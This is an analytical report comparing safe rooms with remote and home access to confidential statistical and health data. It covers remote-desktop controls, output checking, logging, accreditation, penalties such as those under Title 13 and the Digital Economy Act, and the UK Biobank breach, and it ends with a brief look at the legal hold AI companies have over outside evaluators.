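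Henderson's case shows that home access can be very different from institutional access for a researcher. Ritchie likewise calls home access the "big (and positive) step change", though remote access from the workplace had already been very important. Researchers told him they valued being able to work for short periods and outside office hours, and to look at results together by sharing screens. Services reported that researchers submitted fewer outputs for release, and that home access helped disabled people and those with little time.

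Ritchie concludes that remote and home access have "greatly increased research productivity", but he did not compare how much work people completed before and after the change, so his evidence cannot show how large the increase was. He interviewed staff at secure facilities in 2022 and drew on conversations with users and data professionals, but did not formally interview researchers for the review. Matthews and Henderson had both obtained permission and were pleased with the result, so their accounts don't cover the experience of researchers whose data owners refused.

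Still, the gains are hard to doubt. Removing a journey saves time even if nobody measures it, and Nagaraj and Tranchero had already found that American economists used confidential data more when they had a centre on campus. HMRC's research with users and non-users of the Datalab also identified its single location as a major barrier. It is uncertain how large the gains are and how many researchers benefit.

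Ritchie found in 2024 that home access did not seem to be reducing demand for SafePods, and that researchers sometimes had to book weeks in advance. Some data owners insisted on a safe room, and some universities had never set up the remote connection their researchers needed to work elsewhere.

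## How does a remote desktop stop confidential data from leaving?

Remote desktop software sends the user a picture of the screen. It can usually copy and print files too, so data services switch those two functions off. They also restrict who can connect and check results before releasing them. These measures don't stop a user from photographing the screen or writing down what it shows.

Suppose an economist at a British university has permission to work at home on a wage survey held in SecureLab, the UK Data Service's remote desktop, and wants to publish a table from it.

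### Logging in

She first needs a computer that her university manages, because the UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) doesn't allow her to use her own laptop. The computer must have anti-malware software and install security updates within 14 days of their release. It must not run screen capture tools or programs that let outsiders connect to it. These rules reduce the chance that hidden software is recording her screen, which would get around every later control, but an attacker may still exploit a new flaw before the update arrives.

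According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*, researchers with home access can use a personal computer, but they may not keep phones, tablets or other computers in the room.

Many services require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, because passwords can be stolen. The system described in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) makes this compulsory. ONS bans phones during a session except for receiving these codes. But a second proof cannot stop a researcher from logging in and then letting someone else use the computer.

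The economist connects through her university's VPN, which encrypts her traffic so that someone who has tampered with her home router cannot read it. Someone standing behind her could still read her screen.

Many services also accept connections only from network addresses on an approved list. A thief who has the password and the code still cannot log in unless he also controls a computer at an approved address. The list has to stay current. *Homeworking for Special Licence and Secure Access Data* (Ife and Clarke, 2025) counts a new device, network address or office as a change in circumstances.

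### Direct links and virtual hosts

Approved lists are harder to use when people work at home, because every household has a different network address and many addresses change over time. In August 2024, Ritchie described two ways of connecting. With a direct link, the researcher's computer connects straight to the data service. With a virtual host, it connects to a machine at the university, which then connects to the data service. SecureLab's home access resembles the second design, since the economist has to go through an approved computer at her university.

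The designs differ in who can tell where a researcher is. Suppose she takes her laptop to Spain. If she connects directly, the connection may come from a Spanish network address, and the service can refuse it. If she goes through a virtual host, the connection comes from her university's address wherever she is, so only the university could notice that she is abroad.

A virtual host has the advantage of a fixed address, which the service can put on its approved list. Services that let researchers connect directly from home did not restrict which addresses could connect. A virtual host can also add a second layer of encryption, but Ritchie found that researchers sometimes reached the host over an unencrypted connection. He suspects that some institutions never made these choices deliberately.

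A direct link is better for enforcing a ban on access from abroad, but it gives only weak evidence of where a researcher is. A network address usually indicates a country or city, not a house, and a researcher can disguise it with a commercial VPN. Neither design can confirm that a researcher is following ONS's rule to work only at a registered home address.

Ritchie expects researchers to ignore such a rule when it seems excessive, for example when it stops an academic from working over a secure network at another university. He would rather ban public places and public networks. He has no evidence of how well people follow either kind of rule.

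### Inside the session

Unless the service prevents it, the software lets the economist copy and paste between her computer and the server, open either machine's files from the other, and print at home. Any of these would let her take out a whole dataset in a few seconds.

*Design choices* describes how a service can set these functions separately for each environment. The system it describes blocks the sharing of disks, clipboards and other devices for all but its less sensitive data. In that system, only the machines that handle remote desktop connections accept connections from outside. SATRE, a British specification for secure research environments, requires services to stop users from copying data out through the clipboard, but services may let users paste data in.

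With these functions off, the economist cannot move a file to her laptop. She could still save the picture with a screenshot program, one screen at a time. The UK Data Service forbids this, but the server cannot prevent it because the program would run on her laptop.

The remote machine also has no internet access, so she cannot email the data or upload them to a website. Services sometimes make exceptions for software. Some commercial programs have to contact a licensing server before they start, and SATRE requires services to make sure that only licensing information goes out. Services may also let researchers install packages from public collections of Python and R code. A malicious package could try to send data out through the same connection, so some services scan packages or allow only approved ones.

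Each project has its own space on the server. At France's CASD, each project has its own server, according to CASD's *Infrastructure*. This separation stops the economist from combining her wage survey with records she may use only for another project, but it does not limit what she can learn by combining datasets within one project. The UK Data Service acknowledges that linking its business datasets can produce records that directly identify a company. It allows such records inside SecureLab but rejects any output that would identify the company.

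A researcher may also want to bring in code she wrote elsewhere. FSRDC researchers have to send their code to an administrator with a form, and the code must not contain data. If they want to add a dataset that was not in their proposal, they have to explain how they will use it and whether they will link it to other records. CASD's staff also do all the importing, and they refuse executable files.

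These checks keep out malicious programs and lists of names that someone could match against the records. But a researcher who knows a person's birth date and address can still type them in and search for that person.

### Getting the table out

The economist's table can leave only through the output check. Two trained staff members at the UK Data Service examine the table. They accept only results that are ready for publication or a formal presentation, which limits how many versions of the same table they have to compare.

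One common test is whether a company could use a published total to estimate a competitor's figure. Under the p-percent rule, as the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers define it, a total fails if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contribution to within *p* percent.

Suppose the table shows that four firms in a town pay a total of £118 million in wages. The largest pays £90 million, and the others pay £25 million, £2 million and £1 million. The second-largest firm can subtract its own £25 million from the total to get £93 million, which is 3.3% above the largest firm's true figure. If *p* is 10, the checker refuses the table. The economist could combine the town with a neighbouring one and try again.

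Someone who knew the exact thresholds could infer confidential data from what a service had published or withheld, and the FSRDCs keep some of theirs confidential. They also count each project's releases cumulatively, so a researcher cannot avoid closer review by splitting a large request into small ones.

The FSRDCs tell researchers to allow at least six weeks for a typical release, although they can get the sign and statistical significance of an estimate faster. The average at CASD is one or two working days, according to its *User Guide*. A CASD project gets 20 export credits by default, and each covers 30 minutes of checking.

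If the data's owner agrees, researchers on some CASD projects can request automatic exports, which nobody examines beforehand. Software checks the size and frequency of the exports, and the owner may review them later. This is quick, but if an export reveals someone's information, a later review cannot undo the disclosure.

Checkers are better at catching mistakes than deliberate leaks. They can recognise a small cell in a table, but even a careful checker could miss individual values that a determined researcher has hidden in the decimal places of a harmless-looking result.

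### A terminal instead of a laptop

CASD's researchers connect through the SD-Box, a small terminal that CASD designed and rents to their institutions, instead of an ordinary computer. According to CASD's *Technology*, its servers accept connections only from these boxes, through encrypted tunnels. The box stores no data, and researchers may attach only a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse.

To log in, a researcher inserts a smartcard and puts a finger on the box's sensor. The card contains an encrypted record of the fingerprint, and CASD does not keep a copy. Researchers get the card at a compulsory session of about three hours on CASD's premises, and have to return in person if they lose it. Removing the card closes the view but leaves any calculations running. A newer version of the login needs only one fingerprint check to open the project spaces.

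A stolen card does not work without the right fingerprint, although a researcher could still log in for someone else. The box's main advantage over a laptop is that it does less. Nobody reads email or installs games on it, so malicious software has fewer ways to get in, and it has no other program that could save the picture on the screen. The disadvantage is that institutions have to rent a separate device and install it in an office that researchers can lock.

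A researcher can still photograph the monitor connected to the box. CASD forbids photographs of the screen, even when it shows only an error message, unless CASD's staff have asked for one in writing. The SafePod Network, which runs Britain's shared booths, has been developing SafePack, a portable case meant to detect this. The network's *Secure data access Services* describes a prototype with a security camera, monitor protection and location tracking. The network expected to launch SafePack in 2026.

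### What fits on one screen

How much harm a researcher can do by reading or photographing the screen depends on whether they want the whole dataset or one record.

A remote desktop might display a file of 100,000 hospital admissions 50 rows at a time, with columns for each patient's year of birth, sex, district, admission date and diagnosis. Each screen would show 0.05% of the file. A researcher could photograph all of it, but that would be tedious and conspicuous, since it would take 2,000 pictures, or nearly three hours at five seconds each.

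Suppose the researcher only wants to know about a neighbour, a woman of 52 who went into hospital on 3 March. The researcher filters the file by sex, year of birth, district and date. One row remains, with "alcohol dependence" in its last column. The researcher has learned something private without copying anything, and could repeat it to the neighbour's employer from memory. Limiting each screen to ten rows, or even one, would not have prevented this.

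More detailed columns make people easier to identify. Rocher and colleagues found that full date of birth, area of residence, marital status and gender together single out 78.7% of people. If the columns gave those four attributes instead, about 39 of the 50 rows would each fit only one person.

A leak can involve less than a full row of data. At the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, even revealing that a person or company is in the data counts as a disclosure. With tax records, this would show that someone had filed a return.

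Services rely mainly on rules to keep researchers from taking out what they see on the screen. The UK Data Service forbids copying anything from it. The *Rules for researchers* of UK LLC, a British service for data from long-running population studies, ban screenshots taken with a phone or a software tool. Even a single number that a researcher could easily remember has to go through the output check. FSRDC researchers may not put unreleased results from memory into an email, even to Census Bureau staff.

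These rules guide honest researchers, but a service is unlikely to catch someone who breaks them secretly. Its logs may show that the researcher searched for the neighbour, but not what happened afterwards.

### Showing the screen to a colleague

Researchers often want to show their screen to a colleague on a video call. Screen sharing can reduce leaks, because researchers can discuss unfinished results without asking the service to release them. But someone without approval might be watching, or the software might record the call. Sharing also sends the picture beyond the connection the service approved, to a second computer that the service may never have checked.

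Every British remote desktop service that Ritchie reviewed allowed accredited researchers to share screens with each other, but none had a formal policy on it, an approach he described in 2024 as "don't ask, don't tell". The services could not detect screen sharing and expected that researchers would do it anyway. Some also feared that data owners would object to a written policy allowing it.

Some services now have written rules on screen sharing. UK LLC allows researchers to share their screens with other approved researchers on the same project. The University of Dundee's health data service, HIC, also approves "view-only" users, who have no login of their own and can see the data only by joining a video call with someone who does. HIC's *How to safely screen share within the TRE* tells the person sharing to check that everyone is approved, show one application instead of the whole screen,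 and turn off recording and transcription. They may share from a library only if they sit in a booth where nobody can look over their shoulder.

Elsewhere the rules are stricter or less clear. SafePods do not allow screen sharing. FSRDC researchers can work together and chat inside the secure system, but may not discuss unreleased results outside the laboratory, even with project colleagues. The UK Data Service lets people on the same SecureLab project see each other's screens, but they may share unchecked outputs only in their project area. It also bans screen capture tools, which could be taken to include video-call software.

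A written rule on screen sharing is probably safer than no rule. Researchers share screens either way, and without a rule they may not think to turn off the recording.

### What only a room can control

A remote desktop and a safe room use mostly the same controls to stop someone from copying a whole file. In the American system, for example, researchers use the same virtual desktop in the laboratory and at home.

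| Control | FSRDC laboratory | Approved home workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and processing | Central servers | Same |
| Internet access during a session | None | Same |
| Output check | Required | Same |
| Computer | Thin client without a hard drive | Personal computer |
| Phone | Allowed, with limits on its use | Not allowed |
| Entry to the room | Badge reader and intrusion alarm | Researcher keeps others out |
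| Oversight of the room | Cameras and an on-site administrator | Video inspection at least once a year |

The thin client can only display the screen and pass on what the researcher types and clicks, so it has nowhere to save a screenshot. The Department of Commerce also inspects each laboratory before it opens and periodically afterwards, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The rule on phones is stricter at home than in the laboratory, but no camera there shows whether anyone follows it.

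Secure rooms can also allow printing or writing that a remote desktop service does not allow. FSRDC laboratories have printers, which mark every page with a warning that disclosure is prohibited. Researchers must shred these pages or lock them up, and keep a log of any that contain tax information. The UK Data Service permits whiteboards in approved safe rooms and SafePods, but its remote users cannot print to a local computer and must not copy anything from the screen. Supervision makes paper less risky, but a researcher could still hide a printout and take it out of the room.

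## Can logs and session recordings replace a supervisor in the room?

Logs can replace part of a supervisor's work. They record what a researcher does inside a remote session in more detail than an observer could, but not what happens in front of the screen. This gap matters less when the alternative is a safe room with little more physical supervision than a home, as some are.

### What supervision in a room consists of

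In the United States, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers give each researcher a badge to open the laboratory door. Most researchers can also enter outside business hours and on holidays, when staff offer little or no support. Researchers must never let anyone else in, even a cleaner, a security guard or a colleague who has forgotten a badge, and they must scan their own badge even when they follow someone through the door. If everyone follows these rules, the door records show who was in the room.

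The Department of Commerce's Office of Security operates the cameras, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Each laboratory also has an on-site administrator, but supervision at night probably consists of a badge reader, an alarm and a camera.

Under the February 2026 handbook, researchers can listen to music stored on their phones while they work. A U.S. Census Bureau web page from September 2025 permits phones only for emergencies. Under either rule, there may be a phone camera in the room, and someone watching the security footage would struggle to tell whether a researcher is choosing a song or photographing the monitor. The programme bans phones when researchers work at home, but there is no security footage there.

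Sharing a room also creates a small risk. All researchers at the centres take annual training on protecting tax records, even if their projects don't use any, because they might see some by accident in the laboratory.

ONS's rooms in Titchfield and Newport are open for shorter hours, from 9am to 4pm on weekdays. Researchers book a terminal and complete a security declaration when they arrive. Those who connect through an approved employer can work at any hour, according to the University of Dundee's *Secure access data assured organisational connectivity*. ONS bans phones, except for login codes, both in its rooms and at home. It does not state in its published access rules whether staff or cameras monitor the rooms.

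Some universities run their own rooms for ONS data and set their own penalties. The University of Surrey's *Security Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2024) imposes a six-month ban, which can become permanent, for using a phone for anything except logging in, and a one-month ban for bringing in food or a drink.

Other rooms ban phones entirely. The Scottish Longitudinal Study's *SLS Safe Setting User Agreement* (2025) bars researchers from taking them in. According to the University of Leeds' *Safe Rooms*, researchers there must leave phones, pens and paper in lockers, and the university records who enters which room and when. NISRA's room in Belfast, which is constantly supervised, is the closest to the traditional arrangement.

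A home can match the American laboratory fairly closely, apart from the cameras and the administrator, but not a room where researchers hand over their phones at the door.

### Preventing, detecting and deterring

A control can prevent a leak, detect one, or deter people from trying. Locking phones away prevents photographs of the screen, and the output check is also preventive. Logs mostly help to detect leaks and deter attempts.

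Suppose a researcher looks up a neighbour's hospital admission and tells the neighbour's employer about it. If the service reads the log a week later, it can suspend him, find out which records he opened and warn the neighbour, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

A supervisor across the room would see only that the researcher was typing. She could in principle interrupt the search, but she would have to be reading his screen and realise within seconds that he was looking for a particular person.

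Logs can deter people even when nobody reads them, as long as researchers think somebody might. The user agreement for NHS England's secure research environment for health records lets NHS England audit anyone's use at any time without notice and share the findings with the user's organisation (NHS England, 2024). The threat of an audit takes little effort to maintain, but it may stop working if researchers come to believe that the audits never happen.

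### What the logs record

A login log records which account connected, when, and often from what network address, but not who was at the keyboard. A file-access log lists the files a researcher opened. In the neighbour's case, it would show only that he opened the admissions file, which he had permission to do.

To find the search itself, the service needs a record of the researcher's commands, including the filters he used. NHS England keeps a similar record. Researchers can reach its data only through an analysis platform called Databricks, and a separate tool records every query they run there. But a query doesn't show which results someone read. If the researcher had requested all the admissions in his district and scrolled down to his neighbour's, the query would have looked like ordinary research.

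Four services have published these details about their monitoring:

| Service | What it records or monitors | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | All activity by users of the research data centers | Its computer staff |
| NHS England | Every query, plus round-the-clock monitoring of infrastructure | A cyber security centre monitors the infrastructure; no reviewer named for queries |
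| UK Data Service | All activity in SecureLab, to spot suspicious behaviour and for audits | Not stated |
| ONS | "Continuous compliance monitoring" of every access route, without details | Not stated |

None of these descriptions covers how long the service keeps its logs. Someone may discover a leak years after the session, and a service that deletes its logs after six months would then have none to check.

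HDR UK's *SAFE Setting Principles*, a set of standards from Britain's health data research institute, would require services to log access and activity and to publish how they review the logs, whether by software or by hand. A service has good reason to keep the exact triggers for an alert secret, since publishing them could help people avoid detection, but it could still publish who reads the logs, how often, and when it deletes them.

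### Recording the screen

A video of the session would fill some of the gaps in a log. The server already produces the picture it sends to the researcher, so it could save it as continuous video or as a screenshot every few seconds. The recording would show the neighbour's row appearing, even if the researcher had found it by scrolling, but not a phone pointed at the monitor or a friend reading along.

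It is unclear how many data services record sessions this way. The UK Data Service's guide does not specify whether its record of "all user activity" includes video, and the other three services in the table do not appear to mention screen video in their published rules.

Recording sessions also creates a security risk, because each video is another copy of confidential records that the service would have to protect as carefully as the original data. Keeping the videos for a long time would help with investigations but would also give a thief more to steal.

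### Too much to watch

Reviewing everything by hand would be impractical for a large service. If a service had 700 active projects, each producing ten hours of sessions a week, watching every recording would take 200 people working 35 hours a week at normal speed, and 25 people even at eight times that speed.

A service could instead review a random sample of sessions. Suppose staff check 5% of sessions and always recognise misuse. Someone who looks up a neighbour in one session has a 5% chance of being caught, rising to 64% (1 − 0.95^20) if they do it in 20 sessions. Sampling is therefore much better at catching habitual snooping than a single search, although one search may be all that someone needs.

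Automated alerts could direct staff to the sessions most worth checking. Software might flag a search that returns only one person, for example, or a login at an unusual hour. But honest work can look suspicious too, since researchers often inspect single records to find errors in the data.

Suppose a service has 10,000 sessions a year, and in ten of them a researcher searches for a particular person. An alert that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions would produce about 200 false alarms. Staff would have to investigate roughly 22 innocent sessions for every real search the alert caught. Making the alert less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more of the real searches.

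None of the four services appears to have publicly described software that reviews what researchers do with the data. NHS England monitors its infrastructure around the clock, which probably helps more against hackers than against an approved researcher who misuses permitted access.

### Checking the home

If a researcher connects directly, software can check her network address at every login and refuse connections from abroad, but it cannot detect whether she is alone, or even whether she is in the right house.

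The Census Bureau's yearly video inspections are meant to cover the room itself. The researcher also signs an agreement confirming that the workspace meets the requirements and accepting the penalties for breaking the rules. The programme's public description does not mention whether the Bureau records the inspections or how long it keeps the results.

An inspection can show whether the room has a door, who could see the screen and what equipment is on the desk. But if a researcher works at home for 500 hours a year and the inspection lasts half an hour, the administrator sees only 0.1% of that time. A researcher who usually keeps a phone on the desk could put it in a drawer for the inspection. Inspections are therefore better at finding unsuitable rooms than at catching people who break the rules.

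British services leave more of this to researchers and their employers. In their training session for the UK Data Service, Ife and Clarke explain that researchers apply individually for home access and that their computer and network may be checked. They describe no inspection of the room. The service reserves the right to enter premises where people use its data, but doesn't say whether this includes homes.

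*Security and Usage Policy for the ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* (Paxton-Denny, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the University of Plymouth's rules for working from home. Researchers should work in a separate room from the rest of the household. If they can't, they should position the screen so that others cannot read it, using a privacy filter if necessary. They also have to secure their home Wi-Fi. The policy does not provide for home visits to check that researchers follow these rules.

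### How often do logs reveal a breach?

There is little public evidence on this question, although some services must have it. When the Census Bureau investigates a suspected breach of personal information at a research data center, it tries to establish whether the researcher reported the breach or someone else identified it. The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with harsher penalties for deliberate breaches that the service or a third party discovers than for accidental ones that researchers report themselves. Neither organisation's policy includes figures on how breaches became known.

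The Census Bureau and the UK Data Service both rely heavily on people to report problems. Anyone who suspects a breach of personal information at an American centre must tell the Census Bureau's incident team within an hour. The UK Data Service requires users to report other people's breaches as well as their own. These rules would be sensible even with excellent logs, because a log cannot record someone showing the screen to a friend.

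If a service has never found a breach in its logs, its researchers may be honest, or the logs may miss breaches. Staff could learn more by adding fictitious people to a dataset, having a colleague search for them without warning the reviewers, and counting how many of the searches the reviewers notice. This would measure how well reviewers detect misuse inside the session, but not whether they would detect someone photographing the screen or talking about the data.

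### Researchers' privacy

Detailed monitoring also reduces researchers' privacy. Under its user agreement, NHS England can access any analysis they do in its environment, and it may share data about how they use it with the person who manages access for their organisation. Some researchers may reasonably worry about who can see their unfinished work. The officials Ritchie interviewed feared embarrassing findings, and a researcher might not want a department to learn about such findings from a log before she has checked them.

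The main reply is that safe rooms are not private either. The UK Data Service monitors people with cameras in its safe room and in SafePods. According to its *Privacy Statement*, the legal basis is the contract with the researcher, not consent. A command log is less intrusive in one way, because it records only the work and not the person's face and movements. Services could also restrict the logs to security staff and record each time they open them.

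This reply is weaker for webcams in researchers' homes. A service could film researchers for the whole session, which might catch someone holding up a phone. But the phone could stay out of the frame, and the webcam might film children or other people who never agreed to it.

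## Can accreditation and legal penalties replace physical supervision?

Accreditation and legal penalties can partly replace a supervisor, because most researchers are honest and have careers to lose. They are much less effective against someone who expects to get away with a leak. Services that allow home access have less control over the room, so they ask for stronger commitments from researchers and their employers. Ritchie says ONS makes this trade-off explicitly. However, the Five Safes framework includes no way to calculate how much commitment makes up for a missing supervisor.

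### The American oath

Outside researchers who want to use Census Bureau data at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers need Special Sworn Status, which puts them under the same confidentiality law as the Bureau's own employees. They get it in three steps:

1. The Bureau approves a specific project, which has to benefit its own data programmes. Nobody has a right to the status, however well qualified.
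2. The researcher goes through a background investigation and swears to keep the data confidential.
3. The researcher completes training in data stewardship, cybersecurity, and the laws on census and tax records. The training and the status both need renewing every year, and a researcher who skips the training cannot enter the laboratory.

A researcher who breaks the oath faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Title 13 still gives the fine as $5,000, but it has since gone up, according to the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' handbook. The oath binds the researcher for life.

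Researchers in the American programme swear the same oath and face the same maximum sentence whether they work in the laboratory or at home. For home access, the Bureau gave up the cameras and added training, a signed agreement and the yearly video inspection, but no further criminal penalty.

### British accreditation

In Britain, the *Digital Economy Act 2017* lets public authorities share their records for research. The records must first be stripped of names and made unlikely to reveal who they describe. The project, the researcher and the service that holds the data all need accreditation. The Act does not cover records that health and social care bodies hold for their health and social care work. An independent panel oversees the system, under criteria that Parliament approved in July 2018, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026).

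Researchers must take a course and pass a test before they can use ONS data, according to the University of Dundee's *Accessing secure research data as an accredited researcher*. In 2026 the UK Statistics Authority consulted on new criteria, set out in its paper *Digital Economy Act 2017*, which would require a degree with training in research methods or two years of research experience. Researchers would also sign a declaration and appear on a public register, and their accreditation would last five years. Beginners could work under an accredited researcher who takes responsibility for them. The authority would check applicants' identities, but the proposed criteria for researchers do not mention a background investigation like the American one.

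An accredited researcher who discloses information that identifies someone commits a crime if they know the disclosure breaks the Act or are reckless about whether it does. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. An honest mistake is not a crime under this section. The rule for tax records is stricter, because prosecutors do not have to prove knowledge or recklessness. Instead, the researcher has to prove that they reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful or the information was already public.

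These offences have gaps. Both Title 13 and Britain's Digital Economy Act punish people for passing information on, so a researcher who looks up a neighbour's wages and tells nobody commits neither offence. The Digital Economy Act also protects records only if someone could identify the person from the data alone or with the help of published information. If the researcher recognised the neighbour from something only a friend would know, the offence might not apply even if he told her employer. The services' own rules would still apply to him, and other laws might too.

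### What the employer signs

An employer that signs ONS's Assured Organisational Connectivity agreement must meet physical, technical and governance standards. Researchers also sign their own form. ONS warns that incorrect access may lead to suspension and "further sanctions", but its published rules do not specify the penalty for an employer that breaks the agreement.

The universities pass these duties on to their staff. Researchers at Plymouth must report a suspected breach within 24 hours and sign a declaration that they are personally liable if they break the rules, according to Paxton-Denny and colleagues. The University of Surrey bans researchers for six months if they fail to report within 24 hours.

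Even before the pandemic, ADRN (2015), a network that arranged research access to British government records, required a legal representative of the employer to sign the researcher's agreement. Unlike a data service, a university manages the researcher's laptop and can discipline or dismiss its staff. But it has no supervisor in the researcher's home either, so its signature does not make a breach there easier to detect.

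Ritchie was surprised that so few universities had signed up to the agreement, since it asks relatively little of them and helps their researchers a lot. He blames an application form that used to be too complicated for universities, and obstacles within the universities.

### Penalties short of prosecution

Most penalties come from the services, which can act faster than a court and punish conduct that is not a crime.

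The American programme distinguishes between results that were harmless and results that revealed something confidential. If a researcher emails a colleague a table without submitting it for the output check, and it would have passed, the programme suspends her for a first offence and normally sends a copy of the warning letter to her head of department. For a second offence, it bars her from applying for new projects for a year and normally writes to the head of her university. After a third, she loses her sworn status and can never apply again. If she reports an accident herself, the Bureau can choose not to send the first letter to her department.

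If the table did reveal confidential information, the Bureau suspends her sworn status immediately. It can then ban her for life and refer the case to the Department of Justice. The Bureau can also close a centre, temporarily or permanently, after two breaches there within 12 months.

The UK Data Service can require retraining, suspend a researcher for four, six or twelve months, or impose a permanent ban. For serious breaches it also punishes the institution, and the researcher and institution can lose funding from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). These are examples from its policy:

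| Breach | Penalty for the researcher | Penalty for the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking SecureLab's security requirements | Temporary or permanent suspension; up to 5 years without ESRC funding | 1-year suspension; 1 year without ESRC funding |
| Trying to identify people in less sensitive, downloadable data | Permanent ban from ESRC data services and funding | 1-year suspension; 5 years without ESRC funding |
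| Sharing SecureLab data with unauthorised people | Permanent ban from ESRC data services and funding | 5-year suspension; 5 years without ESRC funding |

Researchers can appeal to the service's director, who may reduce the penalty but may also increase it.

Collective penalties partly replace a supervisor by giving colleagues a reason to watch each other, but they also discourage people from reporting breaches. A research centre that has reported one breach this year risks closure if it reports another, and a head of department might hesitate to report a postdoc if the whole university could lose its access to data and five years of grants. The services are more lenient with individuals who report their own accidents, but their policies don't promise the same to institutions.

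### How often have services used these penalties?

The UK Data Service states that most breaches involving its most sensitive data are procedural, but neither its policy nor the American handbook gives the number of suspensions, bans or prosecutions.

Britain's accreditation panel reviewed a year of performance figures in December 2025, but the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025) contain no figures for breaches or suspensions. In September, the panel had backed a formal procedure for accredited services to report major incidents, due to start in December. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025) record a suggestion to extend the procedure to researchers. ONS has committed to publishing a policy on how it handles breaches of its research service's rules, but the policy may not include any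 figures.

Prosecutions are probably very rare. None of these organisations mentions a conviction in its rules or guidance, though a service that wanted to deter people would have good reason to publicise one. ONS has nonetheless said it will always seek prosecution when someone breaks the 2007 law protecting its statistics, unless the disclosure was unintentional and the researcher reported it, or the researcher clearly had a reasonable belief that it was lawful.

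One reading is that researchers behave well. The services Ritchie interviewed agreed that researchers generally follow instructions, and they knew of no reported risks to confidentiality. If that reading is right, either the penalties deter misconduct or they were hardly needed.

The other reading is that services miss deliberate leaks or deal with them quietly. ONS's *The future of the Secure Research Service* reports about 6,000 accredited researchers, of whom about 1,500 are active at any time. Suppose one active researcher in 1,000 deliberately leaks something each year, and ONS detects 5% of leaks. There would be three leaks every two years, but ONS would catch one only about every 13 years. A decade without a prosecution would therefore be unsurprising whether researchers leaked at this rate or not at all. Services could publish counts of suspensions and of how breaches were discovered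 without naming anyone, and these would be more informative than the number of convictions.

### Whom do the penalties deter?

A penalty deters someone who weighs the consequences if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds what they hope to gain. Suppose a ban would cost an economist £300,000 in future earnings, and she thinks she has a 2% chance of being caught. Her expected loss is £6,000. That is plenty to stop her from looking up a neighbour out of curiosity, but not from accepting £50,000 from a company for its competitor's sales figures. To deter the sale, the service would have to raise the chance of detection to about 17%, or make the penalty more than eight times as large.

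Penalties therefore rely on supervision to deter people, which makes them a weaker substitute for it than they may seem. If a camera in the room gave a service a 20% chance of noticing someone photographing the screen, and nobody would notice at home, the same prison sentence would deter photography in the room but do almost nothing at home. An employer's signature would help only if it made detection more likely or the consequences worse.

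However, the secure room never offered much protection against researchers leaking what they remembered. The oath was always the main control on these leaks, and it works about as well when researchers work from home.

Researchers also care about things this calculation leaves out. An academic who loses access may have to abandon a project and explain why to co-authors, and her next employer may hear about it. ONS tells applicants that it may pass their details to other accredited services during an investigation, so a researcher may not be able to avoid the consequences by moving to another service. Many people would also keep a promise even if they were certain nobody was watching.

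These ties are weak for a hostile agent, who may not want an academic career and may leave the country before anyone notices. A foreign government could pay the agent more than any fine. The employer's promise is worthless if the employer is involved in the spying. In September 2026, the British government told universities to stop working with a Chinese research institute that the security service MI5 calls a front for spying, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). Background investigations are a better defence against hostile agents than penalties, although they can miss someone with a clean record.

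### UK Biobank

UK Biobank, which holds health data from half a million volunteers, shows what can happen when a service hands over data and relies on contracts to protect it. In April 2026, people found its data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank had supplied the data to researchers at three academic institutions. It called the listings a breach of contract and suspended the institutions and the individuals responsible, according to Becaris Publishing's *UK Biobank data breach raises renewed questions*. There was no evidence that anyone had bought the data.

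In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher, who led the re-identification study described earlier, pointed out that about 700 institutions had yet to confirm they had deleted the data they downloaded. Louise Thomas, who uses the data for imaging research, was shocked by a principal investigator's explanation that two of the breaches involved legitimate users' login details, and asked what legal action would follow. She also objected to new restrictions on the thousands of researchers who had followed the rules and whose work had stopped while the platform was closed.

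The case is poor evidence against remote desktops, because these researchers had been able to download files. It does show that an agreement between institutions cannot by itself stop data from leaking, and that suspending the offenders does not recover the copies. In response, UK Biobank is moving researchers to a platform from which they cannot download individual records. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that, as UK Biobank reopens in stages, it will also vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly, look for violations more actively and punish them more severely. Inoue (2026) similarly argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that checks on researchers need to continue after they get access.

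### Training against mistakes

The threat of penalties does little to prevent mistakes, because people don't weigh the consequences of an error they don't know they are making. Training can teach a researcher to recognise a table that reveals confidential information, or to turn off the recording on a video call. A supervisor might catch some of these errors, but only when nearby.

Mistakes are probably the most common kind of breach, but the evidence is indirect. The UK Data Service's "procedural" breaches include working from an unsuitable place, which someone might do by accident or because the rule seemed silly. Services also learn about accidents more easily than about deliberate leaks, because honest people report their mistakes.

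Training also makes it easier to prosecute researchers who break the rules on purpose. The UK Data Service designs its course partly so that researchers can no longer claim they reasonably believed a disclosure was lawful. But this could make an honest researcher more afraid to admit an error. The system therefore needs lighter penalties for people who report their own accidents, which are more useful than longer prison sentences.

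### What legal hold does an AI company have over an outside evaluator?

The Census Bureau can swear in an outside economist under Title 13, but no similar law appears to exist for people who test AI models. AI companies therefore have to rely on contracts and on general laws against theft and espionage. Some of those laws carry longer sentences than Title 13 does for breaking the census oath, but prosecutors have more to prove.

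| Law | What prosecutors must show, roughly | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Title 13 (US) | A sworn person disclosed confidential census information | 5 years |
| Digital Economy Act 2017 (UK) | A person disclosed identifying information knowingly or recklessly | 2 years |
| Economic Espionage Act 1996 (US), ordinary theft | A person took a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that it would harm the owner | 10 years |
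| Economic Espionage Act 1996 (US), foreign espionage | A person took a trade secret, intending or knowing that it would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
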